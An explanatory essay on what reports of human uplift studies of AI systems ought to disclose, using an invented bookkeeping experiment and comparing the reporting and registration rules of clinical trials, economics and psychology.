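# Reporting standards for human uplift studies, and what other fields already require

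## What a human uplift study is and what its report is for

A human uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task by comparing them with people who lack access. Most are randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the system. AI companies and governments run uplift studies largely to find out whether a new model would make dangerous work easier, though researchers use the same method to see whether AI helps programmers, lawyers or students. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs.

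Almost everyone who relies on a human uplift study has only the written report to go on. For a company's own tests, this is often a passage in the model report (also called a system card) that it publishes alongside a new model. Medicine and several other fields have reporting standards, which are agreed lists of what a study report must disclose, but uplift studies have no agreed equivalent. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers with experience running uplift studies, attributes the field's weak documentation to its youth and to commercial and security secrecy.

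### An invented example

Suppose a research team wants to know whether a chatbot helps people with no bookkeeping training to draw up the yearly accounts of a village choir. (The study, the choir and the numbers are all imaginary.)

The team advertises at two colleges and a public library, and turns away anyone who has been paid to keep books. It recruits 120 people, close to the median of 110 in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees. Each person fills in a questionnaire on how often they use chatbots and takes a short arithmetic test. After everyone has done both, a computer program randomly assigns 60 people to the treatment group, which gets the chatbot, and 60 to the control group, which does not. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ only by chance in everything else, including arithmetic skill, patience and how well they slept.

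Everyone has three hours to produce this year's accounts from the same folder, which contains a bank statement, forty receipts, last year's accounts and a page of instructions. The control group may use the internet, but the team has blocked chatbot sites and the AI summaries in search results. The treatment group has the same internet access plus one named version of the chatbot, which the team has arranged to keep unchanged until the last session ends.

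Two bookkeepers then mark the accounts without knowing who had the chatbot. A set of accounts passes if the closing balance is right and every receipt appears exactly once. Before the first session, the team made this pass mark its primary outcome, the main test of its question, so that it cannot later pick whichever measure looks best.

Later, four people in the control group admit to using a chatbot on their phones. This is called contamination, and if the chatbot does help, it makes the study underestimate the benefit, because part of the comparison group had that help too. The team still counts the four in the control group, because removing them would leave a group that was no longer chosen purely by lottery. Comparing people by the group they were assigned to, regardless of what they did afterward, is called an intention-to-treat analysis.

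In the end 15 of the 60 people in the treatment group pass, and 6 of the 60 in the control group.

### Fifteen points, or two and a half times

The pass rate was 25% with the chatbot and 10% without it, so the chatbot added 15 percentage points, or made a pass 2.5 times as likely. Both figures are correct, but they leave rather different impressions. Neither is precise. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data at that level, runs from roughly 2 to 28 points for the difference and from just above 1 (no effect) to 6 for the ratio.

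The two measures come apart further if the team makes the task easier or harder.

| Task | Internet only | With chatbot | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accounts | 6 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 15 points | 2.5 |
| Easier accounts | 36 of 60 | 45 of 60 | 15 points | 1.25 |
| Harder accounts | 0 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 5 points | none (division by zero) |

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend the ratio as the main measure. They argue that it allows comparison between tasks with different scoring, because it has no units, and that people without technical training can understand it. They treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the system has let people do something they previously could not do at all. Going from no successes to some can matter more than adding a few to many, but zero successes among the 60 people without the chatbot is weak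 evidence that nobody could manage the task unaided. If the chatbot had no effect, and three of the 120 participants were always going to pass, random assignment would put all three in the chatbot group about one time in eight.

The argument about units is also flawed. Relabeling a quality scale from 0–4 to 1–5 turns a rise from 1 to 3 (a ratio of 3) into a rise from 2 to 4 (a ratio of 2). Anyone with the raw counts from the choir study can calculate both measures, but nobody can recover the 15 points or the 60 people from "two and a half times" alone.

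### Benchmarks, red-teaming and human baselines

Model reports usually set uplift studies beside several other kinds of test, and it is easy to take one for another.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that the model answers by itself. For bookkeeping, a team could give the chatbot a hundred choirs' folders and count how many sets of accounts it gets right. No participants take part, so a high score does not show that users would do better with the chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed framework for such experiments, makes this point. A chatbot that gets nine folders in ten right on its own may still do little for someone who uploads half the receipts and misreads the answer. Vaccaro and colleagues would add this AI-alone test to every uplift study as a third condition. Without it, they note, a team cannot tell people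 who worked with the model from people who just passed on its output.

In red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to produce something it should refuse, such as help for a treasurer who wants to hide missing money. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises stop once the harmful output appears and rarely test what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search.

A human baseline is the method most similar to an uplift study and the easiest to confuse with one, because it also involves people working without AI. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) covers baselines meant to compare human performance with AI performance. An uplift study instead compares people who have the AI with people who do not.

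The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and the bodies they fund for testing AI, draws similar distinctions in its guidance. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists human uplift studies separately from automated tests and red-teaming, and defines them by their comparison with a "status quo" such as internet search.

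That comparison is often missing. In 2023 the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) worked with the security firm Trail of Bits on whether language models make cyber-attacks easier for novices. They split an attack into separate tasks and compared the models' performance on each with that of experts. The AI Safety Institute (2024) concluded that models might help a novice on a limited number of tasks, but added that it had made no comparison with people working without a model. The institute therefore drew a conclusion about uplift without running an uplift study. It disclosed the missing comparison, but readers of a summary that left this out would have had no way to know.

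### The trouble with the word

An uplift study may find that people did no better or even did worse, although the word "uplift" implies an improvement. If the chatbot had confidently misread faded receipts, 3 people might have passed with it and 6 without it, and the team would have had to report an uplift of minus five percentage points.

Paskov and colleagues call the term "uplift" a misnomer, and cite a study of software developers by Becker and colleagues as finding no gain from AI access. The AI Safety Institute warned early on that language models are wrong often enough that they "may even degrade" what a novice can do. *Principles and Guidelines* drops "uplift" as a main label and prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or nil. Its stated reason is that "uplift" makes improvement the expected result and so biases how researchers design, analyse and report their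 studies. The claim that the word biases researchers is a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

Organisations also disagree about what "uplift" covers. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, defines it broadly, in terms of how far access to a general-purpose model "impacts human performance on a task" relative to existing tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition in full. *Principles and Guidelines* describes it as a definition about increases, which seems to be a misreading, because "impacts" covers losses as well as gains.

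The British AI Safety Institute's definition is much narrower, tying uplift evaluations to "bad actors" and real-life harmful tasks. In a later account of its first year, the institute describes measuring whether AI gives representative users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, a boost in "potentially harmful tasks". Vaccaro and colleagues also define their measure as the extra ability to cause harm. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Anthropic uses "uplift" in much the same sense without defining a method, while OpenAI has used it to mean the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next.

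The choir study is an uplift study by RAND's definition but not by the British one. A collection of "uplift studies" could look quite different depending on which definition was used, and a reader who sees the word in a model report cannot assume that any people took part. Paskov and colleagues keep the label anyway because it has become the consensus term in AI policy, and it is probably too late to change it.

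### Four kinds of validity

The psychologists William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell sorted the threats to an experiment's conclusions into four kinds, and their terms are now standard for describing how an uplift study can go wrong.

Construct validity is the degree to which the team measured or set up what it intended to. If the bookkeepers gave marks for neat layout, the chatbot's tidy tables would raise scores without making anyone's books more accurate.

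Internal validity concerns whether access to the AI caused the difference between the groups. Contamination threatens it, as do a chatbot update partway through the study and weaker participants dropping out of the control group.

External validity is how far the result applies to other people, tasks, settings and AI systems. Volunteers who spend three hours on a task about an imaginary choir may behave quite differently from a real treasurer who has a month to prepare for an annual meeting.

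Statistical conclusion validity is the extent to which the data support a claim about the existence or size of an effect. The choir study is weak in this respect because its statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect, is low. A study with 60 people in each group would miss a true rise from 10% to 25% about four times in ten.

Strength in one part of a study's design does not make up for weakness in another. If a study assigns participants at random but scores their work with a poor rubric, it gives a reliable estimate of the effect on the wrong outcome.

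### A good study and a good report

All of that concerns the study. The report is a separate thing, and its quality can differ from the study's in either direction.

Suppose a second team repeats the choir experiment badly. It lets people choose their own group, so the keen chatbot users all take the chatbot, and it asks participants to mark their own accounts. It then publishes a report that describes all of these decisions. The report is complete, and any competent reader can quickly see from it that the study is close to worthless. The first team did nearly everything right but reports only that people with the chatbot were 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Nobody outside the team can tell from that whether the experiment was done carefully.

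A study can therefore meet every item in a reporting standard and still have an unsound result. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM, their reporting standard for a different kind of AI test, addresses the quality of reporting and not that of the underlying evaluations. Complete reporting lets outsiders find a study's faults, but at present they often lack even basic facts. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that it is often hard to tell from model reports whether participants had a day or a week for the task, or whether they were taking a multiple-choice exam.

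How much detail a report needs depends on what the reader has to do with it. As a test, *Principles and Guidelines* offers a one-sentence template that any well-founded claim from such a trial should fit. For the choir, the sentence would read roughly as follows: among adults without bookkeeping training, access to the chatbot raised the share who produced correct accounts by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 28), compared with internet search alone, over one three-hour session; claims about other people, tasks or chatbots need further evidence.

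To write that sentence, or to check somebody else's, a reader must be able to learn four things from the report:

- What the researchers compared. This means the AI system and its version, what the control group could use instead, the task, the time allowed and the scoring. "Better with AI" has no meaning until the reader knows better than what, and at what.
- Whether the AI caused the difference. The reader needs to know how people came to be in each group, how many dropped out of each, who broke the rules, and whether the markers knew which group they were marking.
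- How large the difference is, and how uncertain. Raw results for both groups and a confidence interval cover most of this, provided the report also identifies the outcome that the team chose in advance.
- To whom it applies. The report has to describe who took part, how the team found them and how practised they were with AI, so that someone worried about a different group of people can judge how much of the result carries over.

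## How medicine documents a clinical trial, from plan to published result

Researchers running a clinical trial record all four of these things across several documents. They write most of these before anyone knows the result, so a reader can compare the early documents with the later ones and see what changed.

In this invented example, a company has a tablet that may prevent migraine. It plans to recruit 400 adults who have migraine on at least four days a month, and to assign half of them at random to the tablet and half to a placebo, which looks identical but has no active ingredient. Everyone keeps a headache diary for twelve weeks. A patient counts as a success if they have at most half as many migraine days in the last four weeks as in the month before the trial.

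### The registry entry

The first public record of the trial is its entry in a registry, usually ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) lists what the company must enter: the trial's purpose and design, who may take part, where it runs, whether it is still recruiting, and its primary and secondary outcomes. US law requires this entry within 21 days after the first patient enrols, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The leading medical journals require it before enrolment begins.

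If the tablet fails and the company doesn't publish the result, the registry entry remains as evidence that the trial took place. Anyone can also check the entry to see whether the company reported a different main outcome from the one it registered.

A company that can switch its main outcome after seeing the results has a much better chance of a "successful" trial than its readers think. Suppose the tablet does nothing, and the company measures 12 outcomes, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Real outcomes overlap (people with fewer migraines also take fewer painkillers), which lowers the figure, but it stays well above 5%.

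The company may edit its entry as the trial goes on, but ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the old versions with their dates.

### The protocol

The registry entry is an extract from the protocol, the full plan that the team writes before the trial starts. The checklist for protocols is SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials), which dates from 2013. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) is the current version and has 34 items. According to the paper, many protocols had failed to describe even the primary outcome or the method of assigning patients adequately, although funders, ethics committees and regulators all rely on the protocol to judge a trial.

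SPIRIT breaks each outcome into four parts. For the migraine trial, these are the measurement (migraine days recorded in the diary), the form used in the analysis (the change from the month before), the method of combining patients' results (the share whose migraine days fall by at least half) and the time point (weeks 9 to 12). If the protocol had specified only "fewer migraines", the company could have reported week 4 if the results for weeks 9 to 12 were poor, or counted patients with a one-third reduction if too few had a reduction of half.

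The protocol must also include why the team chose this comparator, which other treatments patients may use, how the team will check that patients take the tablets, and what assumptions led to the figure of 400 patients. If anyone will look at the results partway through, the protocol must name who will see them and who can stop the trial, because stopping when the results happen to look good tends to exaggerate the benefit. The team can still amend the protocol, which carries a version number and a date and sets out how the team will tell others about changes.

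### The statistical analysis plan

The statistical analysis plan specifies exactly how to carry out the analyses outlined in the protocol. The main guidance comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common rules. Under its guideline E9, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the statisticians finalise the plan before they learn which patients had which treatment, and record when each of these happened. Without those dates, a reader cannot rule out that the team tried several analyses and published the one with the most favourable result.

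Even a detailed plan can leave open how to handle events that occur after treatment starts and affect either the outcome or what it means. E9(R1), an addendum from 2019, calls these intercurrent events. In the migraine trial, some patients will stop taking their tablets, and others will get a different preventive drug from their own doctor. The team has to decide in advance exactly what effect it wants to estimate, given that these events will happen. That effect is the estimand, and it has five parts: the treatments compared, the population, the outcome variable, the handling of intercurrent events, and the summary measure, such as a difference in percentages.

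ICH describes five ways to handle an intercurrent event. Take the patients who get another drug:

- Count their results as they stand, whatever else they took (the "treatment policy" strategy, which is close in spirit to intention-to-treat analysis).
- Count the need for another drug as a failure in itself (a "composite" outcome).
- Estimate what would have happened if no other drug had been available (a "hypothetical" strategy).
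- Use only the results up to the moment when they took the other drug ("while on treatment").
- Restrict the question to the kind of patient who would not have needed another drug in either group (a "principal stratum").

The last of these is the hardest to carry out because nobody observes the same patient in both groups. The strategies answer different questions and can give very different numbers for the same patients.

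### The description of the treatment

The next document, often an appendix or a manual, describes the treatment. TIDieR, the Template for Intervention Description and Replication, is a 12-item checklist for this description that Tammy Hoffmann, Paul Glasziou and colleagues published in 2014. It covers the treatment's name and rationale, the materials and procedures, who delivers it, and how, where, when and how much they deliver. It also covers any tailoring to individual patients, any changes during the study, how the researchers planned to assess whether people followed the plan, and how closely people did follow it.

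For a tablet, most of this fits in a paragraph. A course of physiotherapy is harder to describe, because two clinics can offer very different things under the same name. The items on modification and adherence cover cases where the treatment departed from its description, as the choir's chatbot would have if its maker had updated it halfway through.

### The published report

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) governs the article that most people will read. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, give the current checklist of 30 items, and much of it mirrors SPIRIT so that a reader can put plan and report side by side. They have also absorbed parts of TIDieR. The items that matter most for comparing two groups are these:

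| CONSORT 2025 items | What the migraine report must state | What a reader can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3: registration and plans | Registry number and date; where to find the protocol and analysis plan | Switched outcomes |
| 10: changes | Any outcome or analysis added after the start, with the reason | Silent changes of plan |
| 12: eligibility | Who could enter the trial | Results stretched to the wrong patients |
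| 13, 24: treatment | The dose and the placebo as planned; what patients actually took, including other migraine drugs | A comparison that differs from the advertised one |
| 17–19: random assignment | How the team produced the random list, and whether recruiters could see it | Recruiters steering milder cases toward the tablet |
| 20: blinding | Who did not know which patients had the tablet, and how the team kept it from them | Expectations colouring the diaries |
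| 21: analysis | Who counts in which group; how the team handled missing diaries | Inconvenient patients left out |
| 15, 27: harms | How the team looked for side effects, and all that it found | Benefits without their costs |
| 26: results | Numbers and results for each group, with an effect size and its precision | A flattering choice of figures |

Item 26 also requires authors to give both the absolute and the relative effect for any yes-or-no outcome. A report of the choir study would therefore give the result both as 15 points and as two and a half times.

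CONSORT has separate items for describing how a trial generated its random assignment sequence and how it concealed that sequence. Even a properly randomized list can lead to biased groups if the staff enrolling patients can see it. If the list is pinned to the clinic wall, for example, a nurse who sees that the next patient will get the placebo may suggest to a promising candidate that she come back tomorrow.

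Hopewell and colleagues open by quoting Douglas Altman, a statistician who helped develop CONSORT: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". Extensions adapt the CONSORT checklist to designs such as trials that randomize whole clinics. CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI are extensions for trials of AI in health care.

### The flow diagram

CONSORT also asks for a diagram that accounts for every patient, from enrolment through assignment and follow-up to the analysis. In the migraine trial the company assessed 610 people and turned away 210, most of them because they had too few migraines. From there the diagram splits in two, and it would contain these numbers:

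| Stage | Tablet | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random | 200 | 200 |
| Took at least one dose | 197 | 199 |
| Left because of side effects | 38 | 2 |
| Left without giving a reason | 12 | 8 |
| Analysed for the primary outcome | 150 | 190 |

Suppose that 84 people in the tablet group and 76 in the placebo group at least halved their migraine days. The company divides by the number of patients who finished their diaries and announces 56% against 40%, a gain of 16 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 27. The diagram shows that this calculation leaves out a quarter of the tablet group. Dividing by everyone assigned, and counting those who left as failures, gives 42% against 38%, a gain of 4 points with an interval of about −6 to 14, which includes zero.

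Nobody knows how the 60 people who left would have fared, so neither calculation is certain. But the 38 who stopped taking the tablet because of its side effects were probably doing worse than those who stayed. Without the diagram, a reader would have seen only the 16 points.

The choice of estimand changes the answer again. Suppose 30 people in the placebo group obtained another preventive drug from their doctors and 18 of them succeeded, while 10 people in the tablet group did the same and 4 of them succeeded. These people correspond to the choir participants who had chatbots on their phones. If the company wants to know the effect of assigning people to the tablet, whatever they did next, the answer is still 4 points. If it counts anyone who obtained another drug as a failure, the success rates become 40% for the tablet and 29% for the placebo, and the gain is 11 points, with an interval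 of about 2 to 20.

Both answers are defensible, but only one would help the company sell the tablet. The company had to choose between them before it saw the data, and the dated analysis plan records its choice.

### Posting the results

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to submit a table of results to ClinicalTrials.gov, even if they never publish a journal article. The results are generally due within a year of the date on which the sponsor collected the last data for the primary outcome. *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial Results* (Gottfried, 2026) lists the required contents: the flow of participants, their characteristics at the start, the primary and secondary outcomes with any appropriate statistical tests, and adverse events. Sponsors must report failures as well as successes, whether or not the drug ever reaches the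 market (National Law Review, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, 2026).

Readers can also compare the posted table with the article. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the two for late-stage (phase III) trials published in high-impact journals between January 2016 and June 2017, and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of them. That rate is high for two accounts of the same trial, though it includes both mistakes and distortions without distinguishing them.

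### How the rules came about

Historians usually count the British Medical Research Council's test of streptomycin against tuberculosis, published in 1948, as the first modern randomized trial. Doctors then ran trials for almost half a century without an agreed list of what to report. In 1994 two groups separately proposed such lists, and their proposals led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996. Revisions followed in 2001, 2010 and 2025. For the 2025 revision, 317 people rated proposed changes in a three-round survey, and 30 invited experts then discussed the results for two days.

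Registration developed separately. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, but many researchers at first had little reason to use it. That changed in 2005, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made advance registration a condition of publication (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016, *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*). In 2008 the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's main statement of research ethics, added a duty to register trials, and in 2013 it added a duty to report their results.

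The results-reporting law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, dates from 2007, but the government did not issue detailed regulations until 2016. According to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website that tracks compliance, the law took practical effect for trials with results due after January 2018. So the law took more than a decade to apply in practice, even though medicine already had a registry, regulators and well-developed professional ethics.

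### Who can refuse a trial

Several bodies can enforce the rules for a trial, each at a different point. An ethics committee reads the protocol and can refuse permission to start. A funder can decline to pay. A journal can reject the article, which matters a great deal to authors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, can act when results go unreported.

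The FDA first sends a warning called a Pre-Notice, then reviews the case and may issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance, as described in its *ClinicalTrials.gov* guidance. If the sponsor has not fixed the problem within 30 days of the notice, the fine can reach $10,000 a day, according to an FDA presentation. The agency can also seek an injunction or a criminal prosecution, and the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, can withhold grants.

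The group that maintains CONSORT has no such power and depends on journals. Around 600 of them endorse the checklist, but endorsement can mean very little. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* distinguishes journals that only mention CONSORT in their instructions to authors from those that require authors to submit a completed checklist, which an editor could then check.

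### Whether endorsement improves reports

The largest body of evidence on CONSORT comes from a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) includes 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Its main comparison is between articles in journals that endorsed CONSORT and articles in journals that did not. It uses 27 measures of completeness: 22 checklist items, four details of blinding and a total score.

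The endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures. Their articles were 1.81 times as likely to adequately describe how the team concealed the random list (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61), and 1.59 times as likely to explain how the team generated it (1.38 to 1.84). They were no more likely to describe the treatment precisely (ratio 1.0).

Hopewell and colleagues cite the 25 of 27 in the new CONSORT statement, but do not mention that only five of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level Turner and colleagues had chosen. None of the 50 evaluations assigned journals to CONSORT at random. Journals that endorse reporting standards probably already have more careful editors and better statisticians, and they may attract better authors. The five reviewers disclose that three of them also led the development of CONSORT and that a fourth worked for it. The evidence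 makes a modest benefit plausible for some items, but does not show how much of the difference comes from the checklist.

### What editors did about switched outcomes

A team at Oxford tested whether journals enforce the reporting standard they endorse. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) took five leading journals on CONSORT's list of endorsers and read every trial those journals published over six weeks in late 2015, 67 in all. For each trial, they compared the outcomes in the article with those specified before the trial began, using the protocol if it was public and the registry otherwise. They counted a change as correctly reported if the trial's authors declared it. When they found an undeclared discrepancy, they sent the journal a short letter for publication.

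| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| All five | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

The team sent letters about 58 of the 67 trials (87%). One missing secondary outcome was enough for a letter, so that figure makes the reporting look worse than it was. It is more worrying that 13 trials, about a fifth, left out at least one registered primary outcome altogether. The articles also omitted almost half of the planned secondary outcomes and added an average of 5.4 new ones per trial without declaring them. The percentages for individual journals are based on small numbers of trials, the fewest being three at the *BMJ*.

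Editors at *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* replied that they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although both journals had published unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* editors added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals* replied that pre-specification is important but "is not an altar at which to worship". Some changes of plan are sensible, but CONSORT allows any change that the authors declare.

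The *New England Journal*, though listed as an endorser, also denied being bound by CONSORT: "We do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT." Yet Kaplan and Irvin say the editors' committee has required CONSORT reporting in all major journals since 2004. Apparently even specialists can be unsure which journals require the standard and which only endorse it.

COMPare shows how often articles departed from their plans, but not how often this misled anyone, because the team chose not to judge motives or clinical importance. An earlier systematic review that Goldacre and colleagues cite gives some indication. Across 27 studies, the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. In the eight studies that examined the consequences, switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results in about half the trials.

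### Before and after registration

The most striking numbers in favour of registration come from Kaplan and Irvin. They examined the 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) had funded between 1970 and 2012. Each had direct costs above $500,000 a year, and almost every trial of that size gets published, so unpublished failures could not distort the count. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward.

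None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, and all of the later ones had. The suggested explanation is that earlier researchers could measure many outcomes and lead with whichever worked, as in the arithmetic above. In support, Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so almost half could have claimed success if the researchers had been free to choose which result to lead with.

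They also checked other explanations for the fall in the success rate. Tougher comparators do not explain it, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Industry money does not explain it either, because it would push toward positive results, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some. The paper's list of trials also shows a difference in what was measured. About half of the earlier trials measured outcomes such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which are easier to change than deaths and heart attacks, while few of the later ones did. By a rough count, removing those trials leaves 7 successes in 14 before 2000 and 1 in 21 afterward, so the fall remains.

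Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, leaving less room for a new drug to help. The NHLBI became directly involved in running most of the trials. CONSORT was introduced in the same years, and the share of articles with a flow diagram rose from 17% to 56%. Among the 55 trials, all the registered ones came after the unregistered ones, so reanalyzing them cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed around 2000. Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years could have helped, but this sample doesn't allow that comparison.

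The timing also weakens the evidence. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so many of them probably registered partway through. Registering then would still have fixed the main outcome before the final results, but it is a weaker test than registering before the first patient. Kaplan and Irvin state that they cannot call the link causal. The fall from 57% to 8% is much too large to put down to chance, and it is what one would expect if registration stopped researchers from choosing their outcomes afterward, but how much of it registration caused is unknown.

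*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* makes a similar comparison for the 2007 law, using trials of drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Before the law, 10% of 101 trials had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and afterward all 41 had. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 were never published in a journal and another 7 were published with a misleading interpretation. All six later trials without a positive result were published, one of them with a misleading interpretation. Posting undoubtedly rose, and the legal duty is the obvious reason. The evidence that journal articles also improved is limited, because it includes only six trials from after the law.

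### How many comply now

Drugs on their way to approval are a favourable case, because their makers have to deal with the FDA anyway. An FDA analysis found that 29.6% of all the trials the law very probably covers had posted no results (RTTNews, *FDA Reminds 2200 Sponsors And Researchers To Disclose Trial Results*, 2026). On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers connected with over 3,000 trials. In its announcement, the FDA said that negative results often go undisclosed, which makes medicine look more successful than it is.

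Penalties have been rare. In a paper from about 2024, the campaign group UAEM (Universities Allied for Essential Medicines) counted five Notices of Noncompliance and no fines, but said the notices had worked very well. The FDA has since sent more, most recently to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

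Registration is more widespread but often late. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 362 trials published in gastroenterology and liver journals between 2017 and 2021, more than a decade after the editors' rule. Of these, 249 (69%) were registered prospectively, 63 were registered retrospectively, and the other 50 were not registered. The rate of registration did not change significantly over the five years.

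The American law also covers only a minority of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists observational studies, the earliest drug trials and studies of behavioural interventions among the exclusions. For instance, the law does not require a psychologist who tests a new revision technique on students to register the experiment or post its result.

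## What economics, psychology, software engineering and product testing require

Researchers who test things like revision techniques and programming tools mainly have to meet journals' requirements, which vary a good deal between fields. No regulator approves these techniques or tools before people use them. For medical devices, however, a regulator reads the report on how well people can use them.

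### The economists' registry

The American Economic Association (AEA) and J-PAL, a research centre known for its trials of anti-poverty programmes, founded a registry for randomized trials in 2013. The registry held over 7,400 registrations by its tenth anniversary, according to Community Jameel's *Celebrating a decade of the AEA RCT registry*.

The AEA RCT Registry's *Registration Guidelines* require each entry to give the outcomes, the experimental design, the planned number of observations, and the start and end dates of the trial and the intervention. A reviewer checks that the entry is clear and consistent but does not judge the quality or ethics of the research. The guidelines exclude clinical trials, partly because many of the fields CONSORT would need make little sense in social science.

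As on ClinicalTrials.gov, researchers can revise an entry and the registry keeps the old versions. They can also hide some fields until the trial ends, so that participants cannot look up the study and change their answers in response.

The American Economic Association's journals require registration for any paper based on a field experiment. But researchers only have to register by the time they submit the paper, and they may register a trial that has already finished, according to the association's *About the AEA RCT Registry*. An economist can therefore see which outcomes came out well before registering them and still comply. The registry puts an orange clock icon on entries made before the intervention began.

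The AEA rule also exempts laboratory experiments. The choir study, in which volunteers do a set task under supervision, would probably count as one. Since January 2026, the Econometric Society, which publishes several leading economics journals, has required researchers to register laboratory and online experiments unless an editor has agreed to an exemption. They must also submit the full instructions that participants received. Readers of an uplift study could learn basic facts from those instructions, such as whether anyone showed the treatment group how to use the chatbot.

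### Pre-analysis plans

The registry does not require a pre-analysis plan, but researchers can attach one. This plan is economists' equivalent of the statistical analysis plan in a clinical trial, and it covers the outcomes, the statistical model, the subgroups and how missing data will be handled.

A registry entry for the choir study could list the outcome as "quality of the accounts", which would leave the team as much room to choose as "fewer migraines" would in the migraine trial. A good plan would state the exact pass mark, commit the team to comparing everyone by assigned group, and include a rule for people who walk out after an hour.

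The best evidence on whether this matters comes from Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* They collected all 15,992 test statistics from the randomized trials that 15 leading economics journals published between 2018 and 2021, to look for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. When many researchers do this, an unusual number of published results are only just significant.

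Registered studies looked no better than unregistered ones. Studies that were registered and also had a complete pre-analysis plan were significantly less p-hacked.

As with the journals that endorse CONSORT, the teams that write complete plans may just be more careful in general. Even so, the comparison is evidence against relying on registration alone, at least as economists have practised it. The result is also consistent with the rules, which allow entries that are both late and vague and so don't restrict researchers very much.

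### Accepting a paper before its results exist

Psychologists usually preregister on the Open Science Framework, a free website run by the nonprofit Center for Open Science, or on a similar site, AsPredicted. Both sites record the date of the plan. The paper's reviewers, who had no say in the plan, decide whether to compare the paper with it.

Registered Reports begin peer review before the researchers collect data. The researchers first send the journal their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can still ask for changes at this stage, such as a larger sample or a fairer comparison group. If they are satisfied, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, and the researchers then collect their data. When the finished paper arrives, the reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan.

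The psychologist Chris Chambers, quoted by the Center for Open Science, argues that this changes authors' goal from "the most beautiful story to the most accurate one".

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 psychology Registered Reports published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

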